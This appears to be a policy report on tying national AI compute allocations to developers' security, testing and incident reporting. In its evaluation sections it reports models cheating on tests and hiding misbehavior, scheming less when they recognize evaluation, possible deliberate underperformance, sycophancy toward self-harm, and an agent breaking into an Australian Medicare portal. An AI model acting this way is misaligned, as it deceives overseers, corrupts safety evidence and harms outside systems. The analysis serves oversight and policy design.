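- Auditors would receive anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers. They might also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would not learn what the chip was computing.
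- Outside experts would test models before release, and regulators could demand further tests or safeguards.

When he wrote, some of the first steps already existed in a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Under Belfield's condition, companies that accept oversight could buy as many chips as they could afford, and a company that refused would be shut out of frontier training. That penalty suits outright refusal, but it is so severe that a government would hesitate to use it over a late incident report. With a national allowance, an allocator could cut a company's share by 2% or 10%, depending on how serious the offense was.

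The proposal also assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield says the proposal would be much less compelling if larger training runs stopped producing better models, algorithms improved greatly, or developers learned to train across many scattered sites.

The Institute for Progress proposes "Special Compute Zones", regions of the United States where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest in early 2025. The federal government would speed up permits and help pay for new power plants. In return, companies would have to secure their models against state-backed hackers.

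In a March 2025 submission to the federal government, the Institute for Progress (2025) suggests starting from existing security standards, such as the Defense Department's Level 3 certification for contractors. It warns that these standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so it also proposes that government experts help companies screen staff and test their defenses.

The think tank argues that AI companies spend too little on security because they are racing, and a company that pays for strong defenses falls behind one that does not. The same reasoning would apply to compute shares. Suppose strong security slows a developer's work by 5% but also earns the developer 10% more compute. The developer then ends up 4.5% ahead of a rival with weak security (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045).

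A cheap input such as electricity can give a government a lot of leverage. Electricity costs only about 5% as much as the hardware it runs, according to the Institute for Progress, but the hardware earns nothing without it. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, so a company that gets power early gains far more than it saves on its electricity bill.

However, the leverage from a permit fades once the power plant is running. The Institute for Progress puts the payback period of a gas turbine at nearly 20 years, during which a data center might replace its chips four times. The government could keep some influence by reserving the right to reclaim its money, as it did with subsidies for chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act, but this would give it no hold over a company that found its own power. A compute share applies to every developer and comes up for renewal each January.

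### Should the allocator move the units or retire them?

Hurting a careless developer does not by itself make the country safer. Suppose developer A breaks the rules, loses 10 units of compute, and developer B receives them. If each unit carries a risk of *r*<sub>A</sub> in A's hands and *r*<sub>B</sub> in B's, total risk changes by

10 × (*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>)

The transfer reduces risk only if B is safer than A. Retiring the units, so that nobody uses them, changes total risk by −10 × *r*<sub>A</sub>, whatever B is like. With an invented risk of 3 per unit for A, the results are:

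| B's risk per unit | Change if B gets the units | Change if the units are retired |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10 | −30 |
| 3 | 0 | −30 |
| 4 | +10 | −30 |

Retiring the units always looks better in this table because the table omits the benefits of compute. Suppose each unit also brings a benefit *v*, in medical research or useful software, measured on the same scale as risk. Compared with giving the units to B, retiring them avoids 10 × *r*<sub>B</sub> in risk but loses 10 × *v* in benefits. Retiring them is therefore better only if *r*<sub>B</sub> is greater than *v*, meaning that the units would do more harm than good even with B.

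If that is true, the cap was already too high, and the allocator should lower it whether or not A broke the rules. An incident can reveal this, for example if A lost control of a model because of a flaw that B's models share. The allocator has then learned something about the risk of every unit in the country. If A only protected its model weights poorly, it makes more sense to move the units to a developer with better security.

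The formula also assumes that risk grows in proportion to compute. It may grow faster, because a developer with more compute can train a more capable model. Suppose each developer's risk is the square of its compute, multiplied by a number for its carelessness. A and B start with 40 units each and are equally careless. Moving 10 units from A to B lowers A's risk by 700 but raises B's by 900, so the total rises from 3,200 to 3,400. The transfer would reduce total risk only if B's carelessness were at least 22% lower than A's. Splitting the 10 units among several small developers would avoid some of this increase, as long as their security was good.

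The threat of losing compute may reduce risk more than actually moving it. If A responds to the prospect of losing 10 units by lowering its risk from 3 to 2.5 on each of its 40 units, total risk falls by 20 without moving any units. That is twice the reduction from moving 10 units to a developer with a risk of 2 per unit. But the threat only works if A believes it, and an allocator with nowhere safe to send the units might hesitate to carry it out.

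An allocator could also hold the units in reserve until A fixed the problem, so that B would not receive extra units and then resist giving them back. But if the cap came from a treaty, the government would probably dislike leaving units idle while the other country used its full allowance. It would have a strong reason to give them to B, even if B was no safer than A.

### Would the work move abroad?

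A developer that loses compute at home might look for it abroad. The Institute for Progress describes how Gulf states attract AI companies with cheap fossil fuels and trillion-dollar sovereign wealth funds that can pay for data centers up front. It cites a forecast that the United Arab Emirates would triple its data centers' power use between 2022 and 2026.

Suppose A loses 10 units, each carrying a risk of 3, and replaces half of them at a foreign site with no safety rules, where each unit carries a risk of 6. If the allocator retires the 10 units, domestic risk falls by 30 and foreign risk rises by 30, so total risk doesn't change. If the allocator gives them to B, whose risk per unit is 2, domestic risk falls by only 10 and total risk rises by 20. With these invented numbers, retiring the units reduces total risk if A replaces less than half of them abroad, while transferring them to B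 reduces it only if A replaces less than a sixth.

Belfield's answer is to control the supply of chips through a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large numbers of advanced chips to countries without adequate AI oversight. He expects members to reject any country that tried to become a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, because it would undercut their own rules. Only a few countries would need to take part at first, since the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

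He acknowledges that the agreement could look unfair to countries left outside and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE might resent it. It would also need lasting political support. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule limiting how many chips many foreign data centers could receive. The Institute for Progress counted such controls as a reason for companies to build at home, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

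An allocator could also count compute a developer uses abroad against its share at home. That would work for a company with its headquarters and most of its staff in the country, at least until it moved them. A cap would push some work abroad even without safety conditions. The conditions would add to this only for developers that lose compute or would rather leave than comply. A developer that can keep its full share by reporting incidents on time has little reason to leave.

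Some developers might stay and use compute that the allocator cannot see. Belfield concedes that any restriction on chips encourages smuggling and encourages companies to find algorithms that need less compute. In 2024 he judged that smuggling was relatively small. Monitoring can focus on the most advanced AI chips, which make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

He suggests a registry of these chips, which could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would check the registry, and if a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible. The time a chip takes to respond to a signal could also show roughly where it is. These measures would make hidden data centers harder to build, but none would stop a penalized developer from using its remaining chips more efficiently.

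The last objection is that taking compute from a leading American developer might let foreign rivals, such as China's developers, catch up. Giving that compute to another American developer would partly address this by keeping the national total the same, but the country could still fall behind if the penalized developer was much better at using compute. A treaty that capped both countries would reduce the problem further. If only the United States adopted a cap, rivals would gain mainly from the cap itself, and much less from how the country divided its allowance.

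Moving compute from a developer with weak security to one with better defenses could protect the country's lead in AI, even if the second developer is a little slower. The Institute for Progress notes that training a powerful model takes enormous amounts of money and energy, but a thief can run a stolen copy fairly cheaply. A developer with weak security may therefore be using its compute to train a model that a foreign rival will end up running.

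## Can safety practices be measured well enough to decide who gets compute?

An allocator has to find out how safely a developer works before it can raise or cut that developer's share. An inspector can see whether a company restricts access to its model weights. But nobody can yet prove through testing that a model is harmless, and the allocator would usually learn of an incident only if the developer reported it. Developers would also behave differently once their compute depended on the findings.

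### What an evaluation score depends on

Evaluators run two main kinds of test on a frontier model. Dangerous-capability tests show what a model could do, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Alignment tests show what it tends to do unprompted, such as deceive its user or get around a restriction. Developers run most of these tests themselves, and sometimes let government institutes or other outside groups run more.

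A model may score low on a dangerous-capability test, such as one for cyberattacks, simply because it is weak, so a low score is an odd thing to reward. If an allocator gave extra compute to the developers with the lowest scores, they could use it to train stronger models, and the scores would rise. It makes more sense to use capability results to set how strict the other conditions for receiving compute are. As RAND (2024) describes them, AI companies' published safety frameworks already work roughly this way, with the precautions a company commits to depending on its model's capabilities and risks.

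Even a simple capability score can depend heavily on how the evaluator calculates it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task prohibited. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

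| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. If a law had imposed stricter conditions on models above 50 hours, they would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under two of the methods but not under METR's standard one. The standard method also makes a model that cheats more look less capable, so an allocator could mistake it for a less dangerous model.

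METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based that judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Safety benchmarks have a similar problem. In July, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared three of them on the same 18 models from 2024 and 2025:

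- R-Judge has a model read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent measures whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.
- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

The three benchmarks ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models (0.89 out of 1) and the second-worst InjecAgent score (0.32). OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano had the best InjecAgent score (0.94) but only 0.42 on AgentHarm. If an allocator divided 100 units of compute between the two developers in proportion to these scores, Meta would get 68 units using AgentHarm and 25 using InjecAgent.

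Wang and colleagues do not think this makes any of the benchmarks invalid, since they measure different things. But an allocator's choice of benchmark would largely determine which developer came out ahead. AgentHarm also gives a model credit for either refusing a harmful task or failing at it, so a model can score well because it is incompetent rather than cautious.

R-Judge's main score can favor a model that simply labels every record unsafe. The score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels them all unsafe catches every unsafe record and is right 53% of the time. It would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

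### Models that recognize a test

An alignment test is only useful if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and several recent models can tell when someone is testing them. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported on training meant to stop models from scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers or users would reject. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), the trained models misbehaved covertly less often in tests but also became more aware of their situation. Covert behavior increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the improvement therefore came from models recognizing the test.

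A model's output does not always show that it has recognized a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic looked for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity. It found them in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive behavior, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

A safety finding can be reversed if a model behaves differently in ordinary use than in tests. In an example from the same paper, a model passes because it schemes in 5% of tests, below the limit of 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often when it doesn't think it is being tested, its real rate is 25%, which is over the limit.

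Running more tests and averaging the results does not show whether a model behaves well only in situations that look like tests. Suppose one model behaves well in every situation that looks like a test and badly in every other situation, while a second behaves well half the time in both. Each model scores 50% on an equal mix of the two kinds of situation, even though the first always behaves badly in real use.

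It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some in a single exchange and others that required controlling a robot step by step. Among episodes where the model's reasoning was readable, models suspected a test in 19% of the single-exchange ones and 6% of the robot-control ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Yet the researchers found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model guessed that it was in a test, considered refusing, decided that the testers probably wanted the task done, and did it.

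There is more reason to doubt a passed safety test than a failed one. A model that carries out a cyberattack in a test can carry out that attack, whether or not it treated the situation as a test. If it does not carry out the attack, it may be unable to, it may be holding back, or the testers may have prompted it in the wrong way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behavior.

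They also give examples of problems that testing missed or could not settle. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that a version of GPT-4o flattered users so much that it affirmed unhealthy behavior, including self-harm. In a large competition, participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. When Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment.

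### What happens when compute depends on the score

So far, developers have had fairly weak reasons to manipulate outside tests, because little depends on the results. If compute shares depended on them, a developer could train its models on material that resembled the tests, or make a model deliberately underperform on dangerous tasks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development through domestic law, includes capability measurements and discusses this danger. It suggests that evaluators could detect deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on the tasks in question, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

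Catching a model that hides bad behavior is harder. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly, which it found mildly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An allocator that gave more compute for lower rates of observed misbehavior would reward a developer equally whether its model behaved better or had learned to avoid detection.

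METR praised OpenAI in particular for not training the model to make its written reasoning look better, for monitoring how its own staff used the model, and for telling METR about internal incidents. An allocator could reasonably make these practices conditions for a share, but checking them takes far more access than running a test. METR says outsiders cannot confirm through pre-release testing that a model has not simply become better at evading its developer's monitoring.

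Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them, and only at the highest level can they rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say that the top two are not yet feasible. This limit is a serious problem for an allocator, because putting compute at stake gives companies a stronger reason to deceive auditors.

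Evaluators' limited independence is another weakness. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions and that it could freely publish anything based on public information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. An allocator would need evaluators who could publish everything they found, or at least report it to the allocator. Brundage and colleagues would also stop companies from shopping for friendly auditors and require a waiting period before people moved between auditing and industry jobs.

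Tests would be harder to game if they were secret and changed regularly. Vishwarupe and colleagues favor regular changes because a developer can train against any test it knows. But an allocator needs to give all developers the same test to compare them, and a developer that loses compute will want to see the test. Keeping it secret would make the result hard to appeal. That is tolerable if the result only triggers a closer look, but much less so if each point on the test moves compute from one company to another.

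### What a security inspector can check

Belfield would set security requirements using RAND's five-level scale, which grades a company by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop, from opportunistic criminals to the most capable states. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND lists measures that should roughly achieve each level of protection.

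*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first published in May 2026, is a detailed standard for the top security level, SL5, which it defines as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders. According to the newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the leading AI companies are now broadly at level 3, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that none had reached it. The companies may have improved that much in two years, or the two assessments may have interpreted the level differently, which would be a reason to doubt that these levels can be used to allocate compute.

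The levels also rest on judgment. RAND interviewed 32 experts and estimated how feasible each attack was for each kind of attacker by roughly averaging the opinions it received. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND describes its attacker categories as points along a continuum, so a company just below level 4 may differ little from one just above it.

The numbers cannot go straight into a formula either, because they give the order of the levels but not the distance between them. If shares were proportional to security level, a developer at level 4 would get twice as much as an equal-sized one at level 2. If RAND had numbered its levels from 11 to 15, the same two developers would be at 14 and 12, and the more secure one would get only 17% more. The allocator would have to decide separately how much extra compute to give for each step up.

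Security is much easier to inspect than a model's behavior. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, which makes an unauthorized copy easier to notice or block, and most staff can use a model without being able to read its weights directly. RAND's security level 3 includes routing access through interfaces that prevent copying. An inspector can check who is able to read the weights directly, examine the interfaces, and try to move a large file out of the network.

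*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Its strictest model for AI would combine audits, in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, whistleblower protection, and penetration tests, in which government experts try to break in. Penetration tests probably matter most at the higher levels, since a private auditor would struggle to imitate a foreign intelligence service. They can prove that a weakness exists, but like capability tests they can't rule one out, because a different team might have got in.

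This kind of inspection cannot cover some secrets. A later RAND report applies the levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas that let a company train better models with the same compute. These insights exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor can see, even if the developer guards its weights perfectly.

Tying compute to security would distort the measure less than tying it to safety test scores. A developer that locks down its weights to earn compute still makes them harder to steal, whereas one that trains a model to pass a safety test may end up with a model that is only good at the test. The main way to cheat on security is to tighten controls for an inspection and loosen them afterwards. Surprise visits and automatic monitoring would limit this, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit finding expire when the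 facts behind it change.

The other danger is that developers comply only on paper. Mitch and colleagues distinguish prescriptive rules, which name specific measures, from outcome-based rules, which state what the company must be able to withstand. Prescriptive rules are easier to check, but a company can follow every one and still leave an obvious gap that none of them covers. Mitch and colleagues suggest a mixture for the strictest model. An allocator could use the prescriptive rules to decide whether a developer qualifies at all, and the results of attack tests to decide whether it has reached a higher level.

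### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to the Australian parliament, the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

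| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
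| September 24 | The government announces the breach | 97 |

The site held only aggregated figures, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach still caused a diplomatic quarrel. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was deeply disappointed that the company had taken until September 10 to notify his government. They add that this was one of several cases in which OpenAI disclosed unauthorized activity by its agents long after it happened. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents got into outside systems.

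An allocator judging OpenAI on this incident would have to decide when a 72-hour notice deadline began. If it began at the breach, it would have expired on June 22, apparently before OpenAI knew about the breach. If it began with the internal record of August 12, it would have expired on August 15, so the notice was 26 days late. The second rule is fairer, but it depends on a date in the company's own files, which the public knows only because an Australian senator asked for the documents.

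A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for breaches. OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review covering billions of its agents' test and training runs. Nobody outside the company seems to have noticed it before then, and Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed it. Without that review, OpenAI might have kept a clean record and faced no deadline.

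Even a report sent on time can reach the right people late. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where it sat for about a day and a half. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it only nine days after it was sent. An allocator that made prompt reporting a condition would have to specify who must receive the reports and make sure that someone there reads them.

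### Why cutting compute for reported incidents would backfire

Suppose an allocator cuts a developer's share by 10 units for each serious incident, whether the developer reports it or someone else discovers it. If there is a 20% chance that someone else will discover an unreported incident, the developer loses 10 units by reporting it and an average of 2 by staying silent, so it has an incentive not to report.

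The obvious fix is a bigger penalty for concealment. If a reported incident costs *c* units, the chance of outside discovery is *p*, and a concealed incident costs *H* units once discovered, then a developer that cares only about compute will report when

*c* < *p* × *H*

With *c* = 10 and *p* = 0.2, *H* must be more than 50 units, so taking away a developer's entire share of 40 would not be enough. If reporting did not reduce a developer's share, any penalty for concealment would make reporting the better choice. Reputation, fines and honest employees also encourage companies to report, but an allocator that cut shares in response to reports would discourage it.

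Counting reports would also favor developers that look less carefully. For example, developer A might have 10 incidents in a year and detect 8 of them, while developer B has 20 and detects 4. If both report everything they find, A appears twice as dangerous as B, although it is half as dangerous. An allocator should want to encourage A, since it learns from most of its mistakes.

Aviation dealt with a similar problem by protecting people who report. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it and makes the rules. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares its findings. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes.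 If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the violation was not deliberate and the pilot has had no other in the past five years.

Two features of this system would transfer well to compute. First, the body that receives the reports has no power to punish. Similarly, a compute allocator could leave incident reports to a separate agency. Second, the protection does not cover deliberate violations. An AI law could likewise protect a developer that reported an agent's unexpected break-in, but not one that had ordered or hidden the break-in.

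Anonymity would not protect AI developers who file safety reports the way it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar planes on similar routes, but Khan counts only about five frontier developers, and anyone reading about an AI agent in an Australian Medicare portal would soon work out whose it was. Developers would instead need a legal ban on using a report to set the reporter's share of compute.

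The drawback of such a ban is that a developer whose report reveals terrible security keeps its compute, while a more careful rival gets nothing extra. The government would still need some way to stop a dangerous model at once, such as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. For lesser problems, the developer could have a fixed time to repair the flaw. An inspector would then check it like any other security measure, and the developer would lose compute if the flaw remained, but not for having reported it. Mitch and colleagues include corrective action plans of this kind in all three compliance systems they sketch.

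The ban should not cover late reporting. Once a developer knows about an incident, it fully controls whether it reports on time, and punishing delay does not discourage it from looking for incidents as long as the law also requires it to look. The law could require the developer to keep complete logs of what its agents do, search them regularly, and let an auditor check a sample for missed incidents.

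### Which measures could affect a share

| Measure | Suitable use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving outside evaluators the access they need | Yes-or-no condition | The evaluators can confirm it |
| A test that finds a dangerous capability | Trigger for stricter conditions | The finding holds even if the model recognized the test |
| Benchmark scores and misbehavior rates in tests | No effect on the size of a share | Rankings change with the benchmark, and models may hide misbehavior |
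| A basic level of security | Yes-or-no condition | Inspectors can see the controls |
| Security above that level | A score with two or three steps | Attack tests can support broad grades but not fine ones |
| Keeping and searching logs, and reporting on time | Yes-or-no condition, with penalties for delay or concealment | Auditors can check records and dates |
| The number or severity of reported incidents | No effect on the size of a share | Cuts would discourage looking and reporting |

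Of the three conditions, only security could now be scored, and only coarsely. To reward unusually careful testing, an allocator would have to rely on experts' judgment of a developer's whole approach, and companies would put heavy pressure on those experts. Writers at the AI Futures Project consider third-party risk assessment the ideal basis for regulation, but they admit that it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand such pressure.

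The yes-or-no conditions are useful only if the allocator sets them at the right level. If the leading companies are all at RAND's level 3, requiring level 3 would keep out careless newcomers without distinguishing between the leaders. Requiring level 5 today would probably leave nobody eligible for compute.

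## Should safety be a pass-fail test or raise a developer's share?

An allocator can use information about developers' safety in two ways. Under a threshold rule, every developer that meets the standard qualifies for compute, and exceeding it brings no extra compute. Under a weighted rule, developers with better safety scores get larger shares. Most existing proposals, including Belfield's condition on access to the newest chips, use thresholds.

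### The two rules

Both rules start from a base claim *b* for each developer, which determines how much compute it would get if safety played no part. The claim could be its compute use in some earlier period. If the national allowance is *C*, a developer that passes under the threshold rule receives

*C* × *b*<sub>i</sub> / (sum of *b*<sub>j</sub> over the developers that pass)

and a developer that fails receives nothing. Under the weighted rule, every developer receives

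*C* × *b*<sub>i</sub> × *w*<sub>i</sub> / (sum of *b*<sub>j</sub> × *w*<sub>j</sub> over all developers)

where *w* is a weight that the allocator takes from the developer's safety score.

Suppose the allowance is 100 units and three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have claims of 50, 30 and 20. The pass mark is 70. Under the weighted rule, the allocator divides each developer's score by 72, the average of the three scores.

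| Developer | Claim | Safety score | Weight | Threshold share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50 | 72 | 1.0 | 62.5 | 49.0 |
| Birch | 30 | 86.4 | 1.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Cedar | 20 | 57.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 15.7 |

For the threshold shares, the allocator divides the 100 units between Alder and Birch in the ratio 50 to 30. For the weighted shares, it multiplies each claim by its weight to get 50, 36 and 16, which total 102. Alder then receives 100 × 50/102, or 49.0 units.

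Cedar keeps 15.7 units under the weighted rule although its score is well below 70. A large claim can also make up for poor safety. If Alder's weight fell to 0.5, Alder would still receive 32.5 units, almost as much as Birch had before. An allocator that considers some practices too dangerous to permit therefore needs a threshold.

The claims could also be bids. Under the Kelly mechanism, an auction method that economists have studied closely, each bidder pays its bid and receives a share of the resource proportional to it. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) describes a general version that first applies a weighting function to each bid, so an allocator could count each of Birch's dollars as $1.20. According to *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026), Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the unweighted version achieves at least three-quarters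 of the maximum total value to the bidders when each bids in its own interest. That total leaves out danger to other people, which the safety weights are meant to account for.

### What each rule rewards

If the allocator measures safety perfectly, a developer has no reason to exceed a pass-fail threshold. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, assuming that a safer AI model always costs more to build. Reaching the standard costs *p*, and approval is worth *v* to the developer. Spending less than *p* wastes the money because the model fails, and spending more brings no extra benefit. The developer therefore spends exactly *p* if *v* is greater than *p*, and otherwise doesn't apply.

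A cap makes passing worth more when rivals fail. Alder receives 50 units if all three developers pass and 62.5 if Cedar fails, so making the test stricter gives developers that can still pass more reason to do so. A stricter test gives no incentive to a developer that has no chance of passing. *Contest Design with Threshold Objectives* (2021) gives the example of a teacher preparing a class for a pass-fail exam. Students far below the line will fail even if they improve a little, and the best will pass anyway, so the teacher concentrates on those in between.

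A threshold can require steady improvement if it limits risk instead of listing required practices. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a ceiling of roughly 1% a month on the chance that a developer loses control of its AI. In its scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times before the developer can reach that point. The numbers are the AI Futures Project's guesses, not measurements. To enforce the ceiling, a regulator would need outside assessors to estimate the monthly risk, which is much harder than checking a list of security measures.

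A minimum standard must also cover the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, models a company that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it. As Bornstein and colleagues summarize the result, safety rules can backfire if they bind only one of the two companies. A standard for holders of compute shares could miss the specialist, which may need little compute of its own.

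Under the weighted rule, a higher score always brings more compute. Let *s* be a developer's fraction of the allowance and *R* the sum of its rivals' weighted claims. Then *s* = *bw* / (*bw* + *R*), and the extra fraction it gains per unit of weight is

*bR* / (*bw* + *R*)² = *s*(1 − *s*) / *w*

For Alder, this is 0.49 × 0.51 / 1.0, or 0.25. Raising its weight by 0.1 would bring it about 2.5 units. The exact figure is 2.4, because the gains shrink as the weight rises. For a given weight, the reward is greatest for a developer with half the allowance, and a developer with all of it gains nothing. Relative to their current shares, though, small developers gain the most. A weight increase of 0.1 gives Cedar 10% more compute and Alder only 5% more.

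A developer gains less when its rivals also improve. If all three developers raise their weights by a tenth, nobody's share changes. That may suit the allocator, because the developers become safer without receiving more compute.

The weights have a much larger effect if each year's claims are the previous year's shares. With the same scores every year, Birch would have 56.9 units by the fifth year, Alder 38.1 and Cedar 5.0. A weight that looks mild in one year could determine which developer leads the industry, so basing claims on a fixed period is safer.

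### What a wrong score does

Safety scores are uncertain, as the disagreement between benchmarks shows. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, Alder's true score of 72 is only 0.4 standard deviations above the pass mark, and it has a 34% chance of wrongly failing. If it fails, it loses all 62.5 units, and Birch, the only developer left, receives the whole national allowance.

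The same error matters far less under the weighted rule. If Alder scores 67 instead of 72, its share falls from 49.0 to 47.2 units, and if it scores 77, its share rises to 50.7. But scoring errors make almost every share at least slightly wrong under the weighted rule, while the threshold rule gets every share exactly right unless some developer wrongly passes or fails.

There are a few ways to reduce wrongful failures:

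- **More tests:** If the allocator averages four independent tests, the standard deviation falls to 2.5 and Alder's chance of failing falls to 21%. This doesn't help with an error that all the tests share, for example because a model recognizes them.
- **A lower pass mark:** With a mark of 65, Alder would fail only 8% of the time. But a developer whose true score is 68, which should fail under the original standard, would pass 73% of the time.
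- **A second attempt:** If Alder can retake the test, it fails both times only 12% of the time. The developer at 68 also benefits, and its chance of passing the original mark of 70 rises from 34% to 57%.

Measurement error also changes incentives, because a developer can protect itself by aiming above the threshold. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) shows that when assessments are noisy, the gain from slightly more effort depends on how likely the noise is to put a contestant right at the threshold. The table gives the average gain from one more point of true safety in the example.

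| Developer | True score | Units gained under the threshold rule | Units gained under the weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 72 | 4.4 | 0.34 |
| Birch | 86.4 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Cedar | 57.6 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The threshold rewards Alder 13 times as much for improving as the weights do, but gives Birch almost no reward. Suppose each extra point costs Alder as much money as half a unit of compute is worth to it. Under the threshold rule, Alder would aim for a true score of about 81. With a more accurate test (standard deviation 2), it would aim for only 75, and with a perfect test, 70. Under the weighted rule, an extra point would be worth less to Alder than it cost, so Alder would save money by letting its score fall to about 48. A weighted rule always rewards improvement, but the reward may be too small to justify the cost.

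The allocator could respond by making the weights steeper, for example by squaring them, so that Birch's weight became 1.44 and Cedar's 0.64. That would roughly double the reward for each extra point of safety, but also the effect of each error.

### Gaming and discretion

A developer gains as much from faking an extra point as from earning one. Under the threshold rule, developers near the line have by far the strongest reason to cheat, so auditors can focus on them, whereas under the weighted rule every developer always has a moderate reason to cheat. A developer can also exaggerate its base claim, since a 10% larger claim brings as much compute as a 10% higher weight.

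*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) argues that tying rewards more closely to a score leads people to manipulate it more, which makes it less informative. A designer can therefore do better by committing to give the score less weight than it seems to deserve. If the weights are already about right for the scores, making them slightly flatter barely changes how the allowance is divided but noticeably reduces the gain from manipulating the score. This is a strong argument against the steeper weights.

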